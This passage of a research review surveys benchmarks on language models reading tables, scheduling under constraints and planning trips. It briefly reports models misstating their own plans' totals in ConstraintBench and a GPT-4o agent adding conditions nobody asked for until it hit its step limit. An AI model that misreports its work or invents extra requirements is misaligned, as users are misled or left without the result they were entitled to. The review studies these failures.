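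Shuffling rows or columns had little effect, unlike in the row-order results above, perhaps because code can select a column by name. Adding rows explicitly labeled as not being data was the most harmful change for all eight models. A room table might contain a row such as "TEST ENTRY, NOT A ROOM", and a program that counts or filters rows will include it unless the model writes code to exclude it. Reorganizing the data across spreadsheet sheets, which the model must then reconnect, was the second most harmful change for seven of the eight models.

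Shi and colleagues also made some questions unanswerable. A model scored 1 for declining to answer or asking for clarification, if it gave the right reason, 0.5 for identifying the problem but answering anyway, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 16.49% of the maximum when information was missing and only 0.46% when the data conflicted, for example when a table gave two values for the same fact. If one row gave Elm 8 seats and another gave it 12, most of these models would probably use one of the numbers without mentioning the other.

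Telling a model where the errors are does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues marked the faulty cells and told the models to correct them or leave out the affected rows. Models with code tools were still 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points less accurate than they were on tables that people had already repaired.

### When the table contradicts a familiar fact

In tests with real data, a model can answer correctly from memory without reading the table, for example when the table lists Paris as the capital of France. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, separate reading from memory with a benchmark called ContraTable. They copied a real database of football players, clubs and transfers, kept its structure, and changed facts that models were likely to know, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They kept related fields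 consistent, so that a new country name came with its matching country code.

The benchmark has 214 matched questions, each with one version for the real database and one for the altered copy. Of these, 61 need a single lookup, 79 need a join, and 74 need several steps across tables, such as finding a player's latest transfer before a given date. The prompt contained every row needed for the answer, mixed with a sample of other rows, and told the model to use only those tables. It did not reveal which database they came from. The table below gives accuracy in percent on the real database and, in brackets, the change in percentage points on the altered copy:

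| Model | Lookup | Join | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 (+1.6) | 94.9 (−6.3) | 94.6 (−5.4) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 (0) | 94.9 (−10.1) | 77.0 (−18.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 (−1.6) | 89.9 (−20.3) | 66.2 (−10.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 (−19.7) | 78.5 (−43.0) | 40.5 (−9.5) |

GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing on lookups, 10.13 points (8 questions) on joins and 18.92 points (14 questions) on questions with several steps. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many cited real-world facts instead of the values in the table. They conclude that models rely more on memory as the reasoning gets harder.

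The numbers only partly support this. Seven of the ten models lost more accuracy on joins than on the harder questions. Wang and Liu point out that weak models already did badly on the real database and so had less accuracy to lose. The hardest questions also require models to compare dates and intervals, which causes additional errors.

The study also doesn't establish how many of the new errors came from memory, so some of the lost accuracy could have other causes. Wang and Liu did not ask the questions without any tables, which would have shown what each model already knew, or count how often a wrong answer matched the real-world value. They plan to do both.

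GPT-4o, an older model, graded the answers. It graded the explanation as well as the final answer, so a correct answer with a bad explanation could count as an error. The researchers checked its grades by hand and revised its instructions several times, but they don't report how often its grades matched their own. The models they tested were also small or inexpensive, and a leading model's score could drop less. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best of the ten, lost only 5 to 6 points on the two harder kinds of question.

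In recommendations, this kind of error matters most when the options are well known. A model has probably never read anything about the Elm room, but it may have read hundreds of reviews that praise a famous hotel's pool. It might then recommend the hotel for its pool even if the hotel's record now lists the pool as closed. The risk is higher if the closure is recorded in a separate table that the model must join to the hotel's entry.

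### Inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets the model draw information from elsewhere in the text, such as a table cell. A feed-forward network then transforms that information and also stores much of what the model learned in training. An error in either part could cause the model to misread a table.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, studied attention in 16 models. Early layers spread attention across the table, middle layers concentrate it on a few relevant cells, and late layers strengthen the influence of those cells on the answer. In five of the models, the researchers blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters caused the largest losses, of 44 to 65 percentage points.

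They also examined 200 lookups by two small models. The middle layers did not attend to the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 74.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In the remaining errors, the models attended to the correct cell but still gave a wrong answer.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for signs of both kinds of failure. Their first measure, *structural shortcut reliance* (SSR), describes how strongly attention concentrates on the shortest chain of facts from the question to the correct answer. For "Which floor is Elm on?", that chain is the single fact "Elm, Floor, 2". At each answer token, one subtracts the share of attention on everything else from the share on this chain, then averages the result over all layers, attention heads (parallel units within a layer) and answer tokens:

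```
SSR = 1/(L × H × A) × Σ (attention on chain − attention on the rest)
```

L, H and A are the numbers of layers, heads per layer and answer tokens, and the sum covers every combination of layer, head and answer token. The two shares add up to 1, so SSR ranges from −1 to 1. The median SSR in the main experiment was 0.727, which means about 86% of attention was on the chain.

The second measure, the *semantic alignment score* (SAS), describes how closely the model's internal state matches the evidence. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. For each answer token t, one compares this list, h(t), with the corresponding list g(i) for each relevant fact i in the prompt, keeps the highest similarity and averages over the T answer tokens:

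```
SAS = 1/T × Σ max cos(h(t), g(i))
```

The maximum is over the facts and the sum is over the answer tokens. The cosine, written cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Because h(t) comes from a late layer, it reflects attention as well as the feed-forward networks, and the score can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret a low score as a failure of the feed-forward networks to use the evidence.

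For the main analysis, Llama-2-7B answered 5,000 simple questions about films, with the necessary facts in the prompt as short statements such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Splitting the answers at the median of each measure gave these error rates:

| | High match with evidence | Low match with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention less concentrated | 5.0% | 22.2% |
| Attention more concentrated | 9.5% | 10.9% |

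A low match with the evidence went with more errors in both rows. Concentrated attention went with more errors when the match was high but fewer when it was low. Concentration is therefore not simply a bad sign, and the chain does contain the correct answer. On questions that required two steps, the error rate was highest, at 54.4%, when attention was concentrated and the match was low.

Each measure alone is a weak predictor of whether an answer is wrong. The correlation with the error label was −0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, and the latter accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The signs of these correlations fit the other results only if the label was higher for correct answers.

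The two measures are more useful together. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on both to detect wrong answers to the film questions. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the classifier assigns the wrong one a higher risk score about 83% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama-2-7B, the classifier flagged 52% of the wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

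Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and the film facts came as a graph of short statements, not as a table. The measures' averages for right and wrong answers differed in the same direction in the newer Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but the study includes no model near the size of today's leading ones. On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, error rates were between 81% and 88% in all four groups, so the measures did little to separate good answers from bad. The researchers also did not vary the match with the evidence, so the study can't show that a poor match causes errors.

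A booking service could not easily use this detector. Both of its measures start from the chain of facts that leads to the correct answer, which the service doesn't know in advance. They also require access to the model's internal states, which companies that offer models over the internet generally don't provide.

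## Broken constraints on time, place and capacity

A model can read every cell of the booking table correctly and still recommend Elm at 11:00, because it also has to compare the times and can get that wrong. Most of the tests below give the model all the data it needs but no solver (a program that searches systematically for an answer that meets every constraint).

### When a slot clashes with a booking

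Calendar programs usually treat a booking as a half-open interval, which includes the start time but not the end time. If a meeting runs from 10:00 to 11:00, the next one can start at 11:00. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models whose instructions for checking calendars include this rule.

Suppose someone wants a slot from s to e, and the room has a booking from a to b. There is no clash if the slot ends by the time the booking starts (e ≤ a) or starts once the booking is over (b ≤ s). In every other case there is one, which gives this test:

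```
clash exactly when s < b and a < e
```

Elm's slot from 11:00 to 12:00 clashes with the booking from 11:30 to 12:30, because the slot starts before the booking ends (11:00 is before 12:30) and the booking starts before the slot ends (11:30 is before 12:00). A slot from 10:30 to 11:30 passes, because the booking starts just as the slot ends. A model that used "before or at" in the second comparison would wrongly reject it.

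The check needs to cover the whole slot. Checking only the start time would accept the bad slot, because Elm is free at 11:00. Checking the end time as well would still miss a booking from 11:15 to 11:45, which lies entirely within the slot.

People also need time to move between meetings. If an attendee has a meeting until 10:00 in a building ten minutes away, the test shows no clash with Elm at 10:00, but the attendee will be late. The earlier meeting has to count as ending at 10:10.

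### How the number of checks grows

Only three of the four example rooms have a booking, so each possible start time needs three overlap tests. With R rooms, T start times and B bookings per room, testing every option takes R × T × B comparisons. If P people must attend and each has M other meetings, checking their calendars adds another T × P × M.

Checking five possible start times against six bookings in each of an office's 40 rooms takes 1,200 comparisons. Checking them against five other meetings for each of seven attendees adds 175. Discarding rooms that are too small or lack video reduces the work, provided the model discards the right ones.

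Scheduling several meetings together is much harder than scheduling one, because each choice restricts the others. One meeting in this office has 200 combinations of room and start time, and three meetings have 8 million. A solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but a model working in text has far fewer steps in which to find a workable schedule.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how problem size affects performance on planning a day of meetings with several friends in different places. They told three reasoning models to write a program to find the plan. The programs were correct for 70% of the third of problems with the fewest friends and 51% of the third with the most.

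The models often worked out the answer in their written reasoning, despite instructions to leave that to the program. Across this task and three others, the complete answers they reached this way were wrong in 2% of checkable cases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Typical slips

A few kinds of mistake recur across the tests. In the room request, they would look like this:

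| Slip | Example |
|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The model offers Delta, which is free and large enough but has no video. |
| Misread duration | It reserves Elm from 11:00 to 11:30 for a 60-minute meeting. |
| Boundary error | It rejects Elm at 10:30 because the next booking starts as the meeting ends. |
| Ignored travel time | It expects someone in Elm at 10:00 whose meeting in another building ends at 10:00. |
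| Preference treated as a requirement | The user would like to start by 10:30, and the model reports that nothing is free when Fir is available at 11:00. |

Whether a preference should exclude options depends on the task. The instructions in *Roles with Rails* turn every calendar preference into a hard filter, which may suit the test problems they were written for. In a real office, the same rule could leave people without a room because the only available slot starts half an hour later than they preferred.

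In *LocationReasoner*, Koda, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in choosing business sites. They asked eight models to find every zone of Boston that met a request, using data on shops, spending, parking and population. The models wrote Python code using ready-made functions. The code did the filtering, so the models mainly had to express the conditions correctly.

The best of the eight models, o4-mini, returned exactly the right zones for 69.99% of the 316 requests. The models averaged 61.49% on simple requests and 33.82% on hard ones, which typically combined three to six conditions. All eight date from 2025 or earlier.

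One common mistake was reading "fewer than 3 competitors" as excluding zones with no competitors. Another was treating "or" as "and" by applying one filter after the other. If someone wants a room that is on floor 2 or has at least 10 seats, all four example rooms qualify. A program that selects the rooms on floor 2 and then removes any with fewer than 10 seats returns only Fir.

Models also added conditions that nobody asked for. One request was for a place to build a shopping mall with at least 200 parking spaces. An agent based on GPT-4o found the parking data, then started looking for zones that already had a shopping mall and kept calling tools until it reached its step limit.

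The scoring counts a list that misses one zone as a failure, even though any zone on it might satisfy a user who needs only one site. It is more lenient when no zone qualifies, because a program with conditions that are too strict could return the correct empty list by accident. The test presumably includes such requests, since o4-mini's average F1 score was 0.57, lower than its share of perfect answers, which is possible only if some perfect answers had an F1 score of zero.

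### Small calendar problems

Google's Natural Plan benchmark, from 2024, is an early and widely used test of planning from a written description. Its three tasks are finding a meeting time that suits everyone, scheduling visits to friends around a city, and planning a trip between cities linked by direct flights.

Recent models do well on most of it. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report these success rates, in percent, for models working without a solver, on 50 problems per task in each of three runs:

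| Model | Calendar | Friends | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that leading models have saturated the benchmark, leaving little room for improvement. GPT-5.4's score on trips is an exception. It is so far below the others that the grading may be partly responsible, since a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each plan matched a reference answer.

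A test with a single reference answer can mark other correct answers wrong. *RunAgent* (2026), which tests a system built on GPT-4o, reports 188 calendar answers that differed from the reference. Inspection showed that 51 of them were valid, and counting these as correct raised the system's accuracy from 81.1% to 86.2%. In the room request, a test with "Fir at 11:00" as its reference would mark "Elm at 10:00" wrong.

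Such a test can also penalize a model for favoring the earliest valid time, which is unrelated to whether it follows constraints. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, found this tendency in open-weight models given calendar problems with several valid times. It hardly matters to one user, but if a whole office relies on the same assistant, its recommendations may cluster in the earliest slots and leave later ones empty.

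### Larger problems with more constraints

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems, 20 from each of ten areas such as shift scheduling, delivery routes and project planning. Each prompt contained all the facts and constraints, and a solver had confirmed that a valid answer existed. The models could reason at length but could not use a solver. A program then checked each answer against every constraint.

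GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint in 65.0% of the problems, and the other five models did so in 44.5% to 64.0%. Answers that met every constraint averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible result, depending on the model. The models therefore had more trouble meeting the constraints than finding a good answer within them.

The 1,200 evaluations produced 4,314 violations, which Tso and colleagues sorted into four categories and a remainder:

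| Category | Violations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood structure | 2,758 | Tasks too short or without enough staff hours |
| Invented identifiers | 691 | Items packed into bins that don't exist |
| Missed specific constraint | 615 | Deliveries outside the customer's time window |
| Exceeded limit | 105 | Costs slightly over budget |
| Not sorted | 145 | Various |

Project planning alone accounts for 1,412 violations, most of them with the message "duration too short". This count overstates how common the error is, since one plan can contain many violations. The six models produced 120 project plans, with an average of almost 12 violations each. Still, only 8.3% of the plans were feasible.

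Tso and colleagues attribute the short durations to a systematic misreading of how the constraint works. The models and the checking program may have counted periods differently. A task that occupies periods 3, 4 and 5 lasts three periods, but subtracting the start from the finish gives two, so such a mismatch would make nearly every task come out one period short. The paper doesn't report how short the durations were, which would help test this explanation. A similar mismatch between a booking assistant and a calendar could shorten every hotel stay by a day.

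One of the invented bins was "b2-1", although the prompt listed the real ones. The name looks like a label for one of several copies of a bin called b2, so the model may have misinterpreted the problem and treated b2 as a type of bin it could use more than once, rather than miscopied a name.

The constraints that models missed often applied in addition to the main task. Models built delivery routes that reached every customer but ignored the delivery times, or chose investments with high returns but too small a share in defensive assets. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 produced feasible delivery routes for 80% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 for 10%, though both scored 80% on job-shop scheduling, which assigns work to machines.

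The models also misreported their own results. Each answer had to include a total, such as the plan's cost, and this figure was wrong in 20 to 34 of the 200 answers, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but reported a total 2.3 times the true value. A user comparing two such plans by their stated costs could pick the more expensive one.

### The load at which schedules fail

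In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) kept adding rules to scheduling problems to find when models stop producing valid schedules. In each problem, the model gets a list of tasks with durations and must give each task a start time. At level 1, one task must finish before another can start. Each further level adds one more ordering rule of this kind, up to 200. There are ten problems per level.

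In a second version, the problems also had periods when equipment was unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. A third version presented similar rules as the relocation of a data center, with server racks, a forklift and a moving crew. The table gives the first level at which a model solved fewer than seven of the ten problems:

| Model | Ordering rules only | All rules | Data center |
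|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | over 200 | over 200 | 95 |
| o3 | over 200 | over 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | over 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 |

The exact levels are unreliable, because one unlucky set of ten problems can end a run. A model that solved 90% of the problems at every level would probably fall below seven out of ten somewhere in the first 60 levels. But the averages over all levels, which run from 0 to 1 and give harder levels more weight, confirm the drop. Grok 4 fell from 0.98 with ordering rules alone to 0.18 with all the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.90 to 0.29, and GPT-5 fell only from 0.96 to 0.92.

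According to Jain and Wetter, the interaction between different kinds of rules causes the collapse. Their experiment can't fully separate this effect from that of the number of rules. A sample problem with 12 tasks forbids about 50 of the 66 possible pairs from overlapping, so the second version adds far more rules than the level number suggests. Jain and Wetter also introduced the three new kinds of rules together, and each might have had a smaller effect alone.

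The models made different kinds of errors. Tasks that overlapped when they weren't allowed to made up 48.4% of Grok 4's errors and 45.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while 93.7% of o3's errors were tasks in the wrong order. Missed start times and deadlines made up at most 12.1% of any model's errors.

The data center results also show that performance on abstract problems poorly predicts performance on realistic ones. On the weighted scale, o3 scored 0.93 on the abstract problems and 0.21 on the realistic ones, while Grok 4 scored 0.18 and 0.48. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the scores themselves are out of date.

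### The same rules in different words

People rarely state their constraints in a fixed order or standard wording. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) examined whether this affects the schedules models produce. They used templates to turn 1,132 problems from public collections into plain language. The problems cover factory jobs, projects, nurses' shifts and university timetables, and the largest have hundreds of constraints.

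GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 29.5%. The average across the 13 models was 15.2%. Results depended heavily on the size and type of problem. The models averaged 97.0% on the easiest group of nurse rosters but 0.3% on projects with 90 or 120 activities.

Sharma and Sharma compared plain versions of 470 of the problems with versions that had different names, varied wording and shuffled constraints, but the same underlying problem and valid solutions. GPT-5.5's feasibility rate fell from 84.0% on the plain versions to 61.5% on the altered ones. Nearly all of the loss was in project scheduling. Its rate dropped from 82% to 20% on one type of project problem, but stayed at 98% on factory jobs.

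The researchers also made each change separately. Shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect, and in five of the 13 models it altered the number of violations by more than random variation would explain. For GPT-5.5, the median effect of each change was zero. One of the changes could still have caused the drop, because the median would be zero even if a change had spoiled a fifth of the schedules.

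All the models ran at their default settings and were told to output only the schedule. Some may therefore have done little or no reasoning before answering, and Sharma and Sharma leave the effect of longer reasoning to future work. GPT-5.4's rate was only 3.7% under these conditions. On the 470 problems, its rate rose from 8.5% to 39.6% when it could write code for a solver instead.

### Scheduling radiotherapy

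ChatGPT 5.4 did far better in a test with more time and carefully developed instructions. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had it schedule treatments for a simulated clinic with three machines. Over 260 working days, the clinic treated about 90 patients a day and took on 1,400 new ones. ChatGPT received the rules, the current calendar and the list of new patients, but could not run code or use a solver.

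Many of the rules resemble those for booking rooms. Some patients can use only certain machines, new treatments must begin at set times and never on a Friday, and two treatments on the same day must be at least six hours apart. Patients also prefer to come at about the same time every day. In the prompt, this was a soft constraint: start times during the week should be within one hour of each other, but ChatGPT could relax this when a hard constraint required it.

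With the first prompts, ChatGPT sometimes left out patients even though the machines had time for them. Zhang and colleagues explain that it had treated the task as producing a valid schedule, without ensuring that the schedule included everyone. Human schedulers would take this requirement for granted, and checking only the listed appointments would not reveal the missing patients. The researchers added an instruction to schedule every patient whenever possible and to verify that nobody was missing.

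Unstated expectations also caused other problems. ChatGPT left machines idle between patients, gave one machine hours more work than another, and placed some second treatments after closing time. It also applied rules inconsistently if the prompt stated them only once, so the researchers repeated the most important ones in several places. They developed the prompt on a separate set of about 40 days.

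With the final prompt, a checking program found no broken hard constraints in the schedules for the 260 days. In the basic version of the task, 98.7% of treatments also met the one-hour preference. The researchers then tried ten kinds of impossible request, such as starting a new patient on a Friday. ChatGPT identified the conflict each time and either suggested an alternative or asked for human review.

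The perfect result covers only the schedules that the researchers accepted. They rejected incomplete outputs and ones that failed the check, so first attempts may not all have been valid. The result also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4's 3.7% in the previous test, which used different problems, settings and prompts. Conventional scheduling programs found valid schedules for the same simulated days, which suggests that the daily problems were manageable in size.

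In a test on six weeks of real records with 2,043 appointments, ChatGPT's schedules had no overtime, whereas the clinic's own schedule had run late on 20% of days. The clinic's staff may have faced restrictions that the records don't contain. Neither test included emergency patients or machine breakdowns. Each new schedule took about five minutes to generate, which could be too slow for a patient waiting on the phone.

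## How often a complete travel plan is correct

Any of the errors described so far can make a travel plan wrong. Its flights, hotels and museums must exist, the traveler must have time to get from one to the next, and the total must fit the budget. These requirements also affect each other. A cheaper flight that lands three hours later may leave more money for the hotel but no time for the museum. A *feasible plan* names only existing options and meets every hard constraint, so a single mistake makes a plan infeasible.

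Travel planning is the best-measured recommendation of this kind, partly because a program can compare a whole plan with a database of flights, prices and opening hours. In TravelPlanner, an early test from 2024, agents searched six travel databases and wrote plans for multi-day trips. An agent using GPT-4 Turbo passed only 0.6% of the time (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, *TREK*, 2026). GPT-4 Turbo also converted the plans into a fixed format before the checks, which may have introduced further errors.

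### An artificial world of flights and hotels

Qi and colleagues built a test, also called TREK, on artificial data. Scripts generated 212,530 records for 375 cities: 107,195 flights, 39,396 hotels, 55,814 attractions and 10,125 rental cars. Because they control all the data, they can calculate whether a request has a solution. The test has 800 requests, 533 with a solution and 267 without.

Each request gives the cities, the trip length and the budget. Most also describe the travelers, for example as elderly or traveling with pets. The agent searches the records, with a limit of 15 paid tool calls, and submits a plan for each day. In half of the solvable tasks, the budget is only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan that the researchers' script found.

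A program grades the plan as submitted, without an LLM judge or a round of repairs. It first looks up the names of all flights, hotels, attractions and car types in the records. It then checks that visits fall within opening hours and that the traveler can get from one place to the next in time. Finally, it checks whether the plan includes everything the user asked for, covers all the cities, stays within the budget and suits the travelers described.

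For two places *d* kilometers apart, the program requires the smaller of these two numbers of minutes:

```
by road:  max(45, 15 + d)
by air:   180 + 60 × d/700
```

A plan must allow 115 minutes by road between places 100 km apart and about 206 minutes by air between places 300 km apart. It must allow 45 minutes even between neighboring museums, so a plan with half an hour for a short walk fails. The agents could call the same formula as a free tool, so they did not have to guess the rule.

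Each solvable task has a reference plan that passes every check. Fifteen people rated these plans for realism and practicality, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5. They did not rate the agents' plans, so their ratings don't show how often a traveler would accept a plan that the program rejects.

The table shows results for seven of the 15 models. The last column gives the percentage of impossible tasks that a model refused for the right reason, and the other columns give percentages of the solvable tasks:

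| Model | Fully correct | Names exist | Timing works | All needs met | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 50.7 | 97.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1 | 92.9 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 93.6 |
| GLM-5 | 13.1 | 90.1 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 91.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6 | 86.9 | 26.5 | 22.7 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 14.1 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4 | 60.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
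| Nova-Pro | 0.0 | 72.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 59.9 |

GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, far more than any other model; the median across models was 6.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost as good as GPT-5.6 at naming existing options, but only 14.1% of its schedules were physically possible. Qwen3-Next used the travel-time tool in 95.6% of all tasks but still broke the travel-time rule in 93.8% of the tasks where that rule applied.

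Qi and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models, which were unavailable where they ran the experiment, and did not test Google's Gemini models. The results predate models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and may understate what the best systems can now do. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of one or two tasks mean little.

### When no trip is possible

In 89 of the impossible tasks, the user insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that the records do not contain. In 89 others, there is no direct flight between two of the cities, and the user rules out connections. In the remaining 89, the budget is too low for even the cheapest trip. To get credit, an agent must refuse and name the cause.

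GPT-5.6 refused correctly in 97.0% of these tasks, and eight of the 15 models did so in more than 80%. Qwen3-Next had the lowest rate, 23.2%. Most of the models did much better than those in Shi and colleagues' data-analysis test, where models seldom responded correctly when information was missing.

The instructions may explain much of this difference. TREK's prompt lists the three valid causes and tells agents to look up a hotel by name before concluding that it doesn't exist. An ordinary search returns ten results by default, so it can miss a hotel that is in the records. A booking assistant without such instructions might refuse less reliably.

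Agents can also give up on a trip that is possible. TREK's error rates imply that GPT-5.6 refused or never finished 27 of the 533 solvable tasks, and that Qwen3-Next did the same on 179. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor goal on its own, because an assistant that refused every difficult request would also refuse many it could have met.

### Few inventions, many unmet needs

GPT-5.6 passed the check on names in 94.9% of the solvable tasks and failed it in 27, which is also the number of solvable tasks that it refused or never finished. Its failure rates for budget and opening hours, 5.3% and 5.4%, are close to its 5.1% failure rate for names. The program probably counts a missing plan as a failure on every check. If so, GPT-5.6 may not have invented any flights or hotels.

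However, the check on names also covers cities and flight schedules but not prices or star ratings, so a plan that described a three-star hotel as having five stars could pass. The program calculates the total cost from the prices in the records, so it would not detect a wrong price in the plan if the true total fit the budget.

Weaker models added places that were not in the records. Nova-Pro planned a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki with hotels from the database, then scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower. Both are famous landmarks, but neither exists in TREK's artificial world. Qi and colleagues attribute such errors to models falling back on real-world knowledge when the search results are unexpected.

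Of the 287 solvable tasks that GPT-5.6 failed, 263 failed the check on needs, including any that ended without a plan. Its highest failure rate was for needs implied by the description of the travelers. It missed at least one of these in 53.7% of the tasks that had any, while its next-highest failure rate, for travel times, was 13.3%.

The user states the kind of traveler but not the facilities that such a traveler needs. The prompt told the agents to work out those needs and choose bookings that met them. Qi and colleagues listed suitable facilities for each kind of traveler. For someone traveling with pets, for example, a hotel must have pet-friendly rooms, a pet rest area, pet beds or durable flooring. Attractions have their own list, and a plan must satisfy both lists in every city where the traveler stays. If an agent books pet-friendly hotels in two cities but chooses no attraction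 with pet facilities in one of them, the whole plan fails.

Some of the lists are debatable. A business traveler's attractions must offer high-speed Wi-Fi, though many business travelers would not reject a trip because a museum's connection was slow. A photographer's hotel must have scenic rooms, sunrise wake-up calls or photography packages. Qi and colleagues cite surveys and other studies on the broad concerns of most kinds of traveler, but acknowledge that they chose the exact facilities themselves so that a program could check them.

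Without the check on implied needs, GPT-5.6's success rate would have been between 58% and 86%. The lower figure assumes no two of its other failures occurred in the same task, and the upper figure is its rate of workable schedules. This range is a better estimate of how often it produced a feasible plan than 46.2% is, because the implied needs go beyond the hard constraints the user stated.

### How separate error rates combine

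A model can do fairly well on each requirement and still rarely meet all of them. If errors in names, timing and needs were independent, the share of fully correct plans would be the product of the three success rates. For GPT-5.6, that gives

```
0.949 × 0.863 × 0.507 = 0.415
```

or 41.5%, compared with the 46.2% that Qi and colleagues measured.

This comparison is valid only if all the rates cover the same tasks. The paper doesn't state this outright, but every rate in these three categories, for all 15 models, corresponds to a whole number of plans out of 533. For GPT-5.6, 506 plans passed on names, 460 on timing and 270 on needs. If errors in the three categories were independent, about 221 plans would have been fully correct, but 246 were.

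Based on the three rates alone, the share of fully correct plans could be anywhere from 31.9% to 50.7%, depending on how often different errors occur in the same plan. The lower figure applies if no plan failed in more than one category, and the higher one if every plan with a timing or naming error also missed a need.

Tasks that ended without a plan can account for the extra 25 correct plans, because they fail in all three categories. Suppose that all 27 naming failures were tasks that ended without a plan. Of the other 506 plans, 90.9% passed on timing and 53.4% on needs. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 245 fully correct plans, one fewer than the actual number. Among the plans that GPT-5.6 submitted, those with a timing error therefore seem to have been about as likely as the rest to leave a need unmet.

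The overall success rate cannot be higher than the rate in the weakest category. Even with perfect timing, GPT-5.6's success rate would have been at most 50.7%, because the other plans would still have failed to meet at least one need.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning 120 trips to popular cities in China, using real data on transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Each trip had a Chinese and an English version. A program scored every plan on eight aspects of practicality, such as opening hours and correct costs, and checked whether it met all of the user's personal requirements.

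With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the eight practical aspects on average and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of its plans, but only 35.0% of the plans were fully correct. That is close to what independent errors would produce, which is at most about 31% (0.885⁸ × 0.833).

In March, Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the test, published an updated leaderboard that includes Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's two averages, 86.1% and 80.3%, were slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, but 61.5% of its plans were fully correct. If its errors had been independent, at most about 24% of plans would have been fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of plans. This pattern is better for a traveler, despite the slightly lower averages. The update corrected some shopping tasks but lists no changes to the travel tasks, so the two models' results should be comparable.

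Reasoning made a large difference in DeepPlanning, where GPT-5.2's rate of fully correct plans was 0.4% without it. DeepPlanning compares the same model with and without reasoning, so it is stronger evidence than TREK, which seems to point the other way. In TREK, Kimi-K2-Thinking did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but these are different versions of the model and may differ in other ways.

Repeated use also creates more chances for error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered four versions of it correctly four times each.

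### Days with little slack

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence that left almost no room for adjustment. The researchers blocked time slots and changed ticket availability, often until only one valid itinerary remained.

A plan counts as feasible in this test if all its times work. Each visit must start at an available slot, fall within opening hours and last long enough. The next activity can't begin until the traveler has had time to get there and go through any ticket or security check. If a museum visit ends at 12:00, the restaurant is 20 minutes away and guests should arrive 15 minutes early, lunch can't start before 12:35. Prices and the choice of hotel count towards a separate score, so a plan with the wrong hotel or a wrong total can still be feasible.

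GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models, produced a feasible plan for 32.67% of the 150 trips when it received the information as text. Five people with graduate-level education achieved 77.86% on a sample of 30 trips. The gap is large, though the different numbers of trips make the comparison rough. The people's failures suggest that these trips are harder to plan than most holidays.

The failed plans were often mostly correct. GPT-5.2 violated an average of 21.92% of the time constraints per trip, compared with 6.48% for people. In one failed plan, a model scheduled a morning visit to an exhibition whose tours started at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. Another plan allowed two hours for an in-depth visit that needed at least four.

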